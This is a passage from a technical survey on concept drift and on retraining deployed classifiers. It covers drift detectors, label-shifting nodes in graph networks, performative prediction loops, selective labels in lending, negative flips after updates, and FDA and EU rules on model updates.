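Retraining after every batch was more accurate than the cluster detectors for 10 of the 11 models, though it used about three times as many training examples for the forest. The cluster detectors were more accurate than the single detector for seven models and less accurate for four.

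Even those seven wins may not come from local detection. After an alarm in any cluster, the system retrained the whole model on the current batch and the previous one. The version with a single detector retrained on the current batch alone, so it had about half as much data each time. Two other versions were meant to monitor different groups of features, but they don't help separate these effects because all of their detectors received the same overall errors. For ten models, their accuracy was identical to the single detector's.

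The update was not local either. A local update could train a separate model for the affected region and leave other regions unchanged, which would protect rules that are still correct. Cabrera Martin and colleagues didn't test this. Also, in their streams, only one cluster was active at a time, labels arrived promptly, and the correct label for an input never changed. If two waves gave the same inputs different labels, they would fall into the same cluster. A local detector could flag the errors there, but a single local model couldn't resolve the conflict.

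### Stored models and separate experts

When an old wave returns, a system with stored models only has to recognise it. Suppose two stored models disagree on a tenth of inputs and labels contain no noise. One label from a disputed input then shows which model is right. If people choose inputs to label at random, 29 labels will very probably include one for a disputed input, as in the earlier calculation.

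In the 60-day example, the first labels arrive on day 20, and a stored model that needs no further tests could take over immediately. It would then be useful for 40 days instead of 20, the same as if every delay were halved. Reusing stored models would also avoid the problem in Dasari's simulations, where scheduled retraining probably kept producing models for concepts that had just ended. Souza and colleagues describe systems that train a classifier for every expected concept before the stream starts. These systems need labelled examples of each concept in advance, so they can't prepare for waves that nobody has seen before.

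Recent cases can help in choosing the right model if they share a context. Souza and colleagues give the example of motion sensors worn by several people. If one person is eating, it may be lunchtime, so the others are more likely to be eating too. Overlapping waves weaken this kind of evidence, since one text message may come from a courier and the next from a scammer.

A vote based on recent accuracy fails for the same reason. Suppose one expert model is accurate on the larger wave and another on the smaller. In a 70/30 mix, when the two disagree, the first is right 70% of the time and the second 30%. Any weighting by overall accuracy favours the first, so the system still misclassifies these inputs when they come from the smaller wave, even though the second model would classify them correctly. Separate experts reduce the error only if the system can choose between them case by case, using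 a clue in the input or the history of the person or account involved.

### When a person or account changes category

Some systems classify the same people or accounts repeatedly, and a label may stop being true for one of them while it remains true for the rest. For example, a bank account may be harmless until a criminal takes it over. Researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, point out that most fraud-detection systems assume each account has one fixed label.

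In *Chasing Label Shifters*, the same group (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) built three datasets of networks of people whose labels change naturally. One covers researchers, labeled each year by their main field. Another covers social media users, labeled each week by whether more than half of the news articles they engaged with that week were fabricated. The third covers listeners, labeled each month by their main music genre, out of five. Between one period and the next, 2.6% of researchers, 4.1% of social media users and 18.8% of listeners changed label.

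A classifier can have high overall accuracy and still fail on people whose labels have just changed. For example, repeating each news reader's last label would be right about 96% of the time but wrong for every reader who had just changed.

Kim and colleagues tested seven graph neural networks, which classify each person using their own features and those of the people linked to them. All seven were less accurate on people who had just changed. On the music data, up to 76% of a model's wrong predictions for these listeners were their old genre, compared with 25% if the errors had been spread evenly over the four wrong genres.

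The neighbours were the main cause, because when a person changes before their contacts do, the network still averages in information from the old group. The models did worst on people who had shared their old label with many neighbours but shared their new one with few. *Understanding GNNs and Homophily in Dynamic Node Classification* supports this explanation by proving that the performance of one common type of graph network depends on how likely a person's future label is to match their neighbours' current labels.

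Kim and colleagues designed a method called CHASE to correct this. During training, it adds a penalty for each person who has just changed label:

penalty = (1 − h) · max(0, 0.5 − (s_new − s_old))

Here s_new and s_old measure how closely the network's internal description of the person resembles the averages for the new and old groups, respectively, and h is the share of neighbours who already have the new label. If s_new is 0.7, s_old is 0.8 and h is 10%, the penalty is 0.54. If 90% of neighbours have the new label, the penalty is only 0.06, so the correction is strongest where the neighbours are most misleading.

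CHASE also estimates the probability that each person has just changed, using the model's earlier predictions and shifts in the person's own features and those of their neighbours. The final classifier receives this probability, the previous prediction and the person's own features without averaging over neighbours. The table gives accuracy on people who had just changed label. GCN-GRU is a standard graph network with a memory of earlier periods.

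| Dataset | GCN-GRU (%) | GCN-GRU with CHASE (%) | Best model without CHASE (%) | Best model with CHASE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 63.9 | 82.3 | 76.6 | 83.3 |
| News readers | 58.2 | 70.1 | 70.0 | 72.3 |
| Listeners | 50.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 | 81.0 |

CHASE improved every model, but the gain over the best existing model was between 2 and 10 percentage points. The paper's headline improvement of 114.9% is the relative gain for the weakest model on the music data, which rose from 36.8% to 79.1%. For people whose label stayed the same, no model lost more than one point.

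Detecting a change was not enough on its own. Kim and colleagues tried a simple rule that replaced the old label whenever the estimated probability of change passed 50%. With two labels, this rule beat the unmodified models on average. With five genres, the rule chose the new genre at random and did much worse than making no correction.

Getting labels quickly didn't solve the problem either. Kim and colleagues retrained the ordinary models before each test period on all earlier data, including the true labels from the period just before. CHASE had a higher average F1 without those labels, and retraining didn't always help the ordinary models. A full history contains many examples of people who stayed the same and few of people who changed, so one more period of labels does little to correct that imbalance.

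However, mistakes in CHASE's earlier predictions can lead to later ones. On the two datasets with two labels, F1 was 5 to 8 points lower with CHASE than without it for people who had just changed and whose previous prediction was wrong. CHASE also treats every change as sudden. A reader whose share of fabricated articles climbs from 10% to 45% counts as unchanged until that share passes 50%.

These datasets contain overlapping groups, since some people have changed while their contacts have not. But the label definitions stayed the same as people moved between categories, so the results don't show how CHASE would handle two waves that require different labels for the same behaviour.

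## What can go wrong when a deployed model is updated again and again?

Drift can come from the deployed classifier itself as well as from outside causes, because people respond to its decisions and the next training set records their responses. Each retrained model then changes the data again.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions performative when they influence the outcome. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A survey with the same title (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) adds that a forecast of light traffic on a route can turn out wrong because drivers switch to that route and fill it up.

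### A loop that settles and one that doesn't

Suppose a card company predicts what share of gift-card purchases is fraudulent and checks more of them when the prediction is higher. The checks drive fraudsters elsewhere, so a prediction of p lowers the actual share, for instance to 15% − 0.5 · p. Each month the company retrains, which here means replacing p with the share it observed. The table compares this with a case where fraudsters respond more strongly, 22% − 1.2 · p. In both cases, a prediction of 10% would match the actual share.

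| Retrains so far | Prediction, weak response (%) | Prediction, strong response (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 9.8 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 10.1 | 14.1 |
| 8 | 10.0 | 18.6 |

With the weak response, each retraining halves the prediction's distance from 10%. With the strong response, each retraining increases that distance by a fifth, until the predictions alternate between 0% and 22%.

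Perdomo and colleagues found a general condition for such loops to settle. Let D(θ) be the joint distribution of inputs and labels after someone deploys a model with parameters θ. The data have sensitivity ε if, for any two models θ and θ′,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε · ‖θ − θ′‖

Here W is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that examples must move to turn one distribution into the other. Repeated retraining converges to a single model if

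ε < γ / β

The constant γ is a lower limit on how strongly the loss curves around its minimum, and β is an upper limit on how fast the gradient of the loss changes with the parameters or the data. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the final model by at most εβ/γ. In the gift-card example with squared error, γ and β are both 2, so ε has to be below 1. The value of ε is 0.5 for the weak response and 1.2 for the strong one.

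Above the limit, some loops still settle, but Perdomo and colleagues constructed others that never do. The theorem also requires γ to be above zero, which rules out most neural networks. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that the data can also jump when decision-makers use a threshold to make yes-or-no decisions, because a tiny change in the model can then reverse a decision. In an extreme example by Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower, so no prediction can be correct and retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

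They also simulated a lender whose applicants changed details such as their number of open credit lines to get a better score. With repeated retraining, the model stabilised within a few rounds when applicants changed their details only a little, but didn't stabilise when they changed them a lot. A formula determined the applicants' behaviour, so the simulation supports the theory but doesn't show how strongly real applicants respond.

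Smaller updates can stop the swings. If the card company moved only halfway to the observed share each month, its predictions under the strong response would go from 12% to 9.8% and then to 10.02%. This works because the full update overshoots. Smaller updates wouldn't stabilize an equally strong self-fulfilling prediction, which moves further in the same direction each time.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves that a large enough penalty on large predictions makes simple linear loops like this one settle. The penalty also biases the predictions. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the company's predictions would settle at 8.1%, while actual fraud would be 12.2%.

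Hardt also shows how to calculate the unbiased answer from three successive models. Under the strong response, the prediction first falls by 4.4 points and then rises by 5.28. The second change divided by the first is −1.2, which is the strength of the response, and the company can use it to work out that a prediction of 10% would come true. But if fraud is also changing for other reasons, the ratio no longer isolates the response to the model.

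### Stable but not good

A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining returns the same model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, because the data never show a need to change the model, even if deploying a different one would work better.

Suppose a bank charges a group higher interest when its model predicts more risk, and the higher interest causes more defaults. If the group's default rate is 10% plus half of the predicted risk, repeated retraining settles at a prediction of 20%, which matches the actual default rate. An error-based drift detector would not raise an alarm, although half of the defaults come from the higher interest rates.

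Minimising the error after deployment doesn't solve this problem. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose chance of landing heads depends on the forecast. Suppose that chance is 70% plus a quarter of the forecast's distance above 50%. The stable forecast is 76.7%, because the coin then lands heads 76.7% of the time. A forecast of 90% raises the chance of heads to only 80%, but its average squared error is lower (0.170 instead of 0.179) because it makes the coin more predictable.

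Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate prediction is always possible under such feedback, but that the predictions are often undesirable. A lender therefore has to track the default rate as well as the model's accuracy.

### Loans that nobody made

A lender can find out whether an applicant will repay only by making the loan. Researchers call such repayment labels selective because earlier decisions determine which ones arrive.

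Suppose a lender rejects everyone whose predicted risk of default is above 15%. Its data include 20 self-employed borrowers from a recession, five of whom defaulted, so the model estimates the risk for self-employed applicants at 25%. Their true risk is now 8%, but the lender rejects them all, so it never finds out. Each retraining uses the same 20 cases and produces the same 25% estimate.

Retraining corrects the opposite mistake. If the model estimated a 25% risk at 8%, the lender would make the loans, observe the defaults and raise the estimate. The errors that remain after repeated retraining are therefore mostly unjustified rejections. These don't show up in the lender's accuracy figures, which cover only approved applicants. If the lender fills in the missing outcomes with the model's own predictions, it adds false support for the mistaken 25% estimate, as in self-training.

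Exceptions can also bias the model. Loan officers may approve a few self-employed applicants who have large savings, and only 3% of these may default. If savings aren't among the model's inputs, the retrained model will underestimate the risk for other self-employed people.

To get representative labels, the lender can approve a few randomly chosen applicants it would otherwise reject. Out of 50 such loans, it should expect four defaults if the risk is 8% and 12 or 13 if it is 25%. If the lender treats seven or fewer defaults as evidence for the lower figure, it has less than a 5% chance of error in either case. The test costs money if the old estimate was right. Smaller loans would limit the loss, but borrowers may repay them more reliably than large ones.

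### Breaking cases that used to work

Even an update that raises accuracy can introduce new errors. A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. As shares of all cases,

new accuracy − old accuracy = positive flips − negative flips

Suppose a new spam filter raises accuracy from 90% to 92%. On 10,000 messages, it may have fixed 200 errors and made no new ones, or fixed all 1,000 old errors and made 800 new ones. If the two filters' errors are independent, the new filter misclassifies 720 messages that the old one classified correctly. These errors are called negative flips, and they may include a clinic's appointment reminders that patients had always received before the update.

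*Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) gives a similar example in which two updates have the same effect on average accuracy, but one breaks one case in ten and the other breaks three in ten. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), negative flips are most likely when a model has to learn new classes. Its method is designed to preserve, for the old classes, the gap between the correct class's score and the others, so that small shifts in the boundaries change fewer answers.

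Another common remedy is distillation, in which the new model learns from the old model's outputs as well as from true labels. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes how Xie and colleagues started with a strict limit on the share of negative flips, then replaced that limit with a distillation term in training.

*RAGFlip* (2026) credits Schumann and colleagues with a simpler method, which averages the weights of the old and new models. Suppose the true boundary is at 0.5, the old cut-off is at 0.52 and the new one is at 0.49. With evenly spread inputs, accuracy rises from 98% to 99%, but all of the new model's errors are negative flips (errors on inputs the old model got right). Averaging the two cut-offs gives 0.505, which is 99.5% accurate and causes no negative flips, because the old model was also wrong between 0.50 and 0.505. The average does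 so well here only because the two models err on opposite sides of the boundary.

After real drift, training a new model to imitate the old one preserves outdated answers, as replaying old examples does. Maintainers should therefore count negative flips against current labels and have the new model imitate the old one only where the old one is still right.

A system could also send risky cases back to the old model, if it could identify them. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for warning signs in language models' behaviour, such as how far an update changes a model's output, but found no single sign that worked everywhere.

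### Checking an update before release

A maintainer needs a test set of cases from the newest period that were not used in training, and older cases are useful as well. In *Trimming the Risk*, Abbassi, Ben Braiek and colleagues (2024) updated systems that inspect popsicle sticks and glass bottles, and validated the updates on a mix of recent production images and original ones. Performance on production images improved by up to 14%, with no loss on the original validation images. However, an unchanged average can hide negative flips if the update fixed as many cases as it broke.

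Running both models on the same cases reveals these flips and makes the comparison more precise. If the new model fixes 35 errors and makes 20 new ones on 1,000 cases, accuracy rises by 1.5 percentage points, with a standard error of √55 / 1,000, or about 0.7 points. If each model had its own 1,000 test cases and was about 90% accurate, the standard error would be about 1.3 points, and the gain could easily be due to chance.

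Reusing one test set for many updates makes it more likely that a worthless update will pass by chance. If each of 20 worthless updates has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

The maintainer can then run the new model beside the old one on live cases, recording its predictions without acting on them. This catches faults such as a missing input column. It can't show how people will respond to the new model's decisions, because people still see only the old model's decisions. It also can't show whether applicants the old model rejects would have repaid. To learn that, the maintainer has to let the new model decide a small, random share of cases. These checks also take time. In the earlier example of a 60-day wave, a ten-day trial would halve the 20 days when the updated model is useful.

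To switch back quickly if a new model fails after release, the maintainer needs to keep the old model with its input processing and cut-offs, and decide beforehand what drop in performance will trigger the switch. Labels collected while the failed model was in use still reflect its decisions, so they need separate treatment in the next retrain.

### What regulators require

Manufacturers of medical devices in the United States can get advance approval for some updates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how in its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). Such a plan describes the intended changes, their expected benefits and risks, and the methods for developing, testing and releasing them. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for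 each one.

Under the FDA's December 2024 edition, manufacturers should keep test data separate from training data and explain how newer data will supplement or replace old data. They should also compare each update with both the original device and the last version. Comparing with the original catches small losses that add up. If each update only had to be within one percentage point of the last version's accuracy, ten updates could lose ten points without failing a check.

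The manufacturer sets the pass criteria in advance. If an update fails them because of a fault in the update itself, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the update. The plan may include automatic updates, and the FDA suggests clear limits on their range. The FDA's guidance is not legally binding, but a significant change outside an authorised plan is likely to require a new submission.

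The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Changes that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. Article 15 also requires providers of these systems to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence future inputs, and to take measures against any that occur.

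The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left both provisions unchanged but delayed the requirements for high-risk systems. These now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. A system already on the market before the relevant date must meet the requirements only if its design later changes significantly, so an update can make an older system subject to them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.
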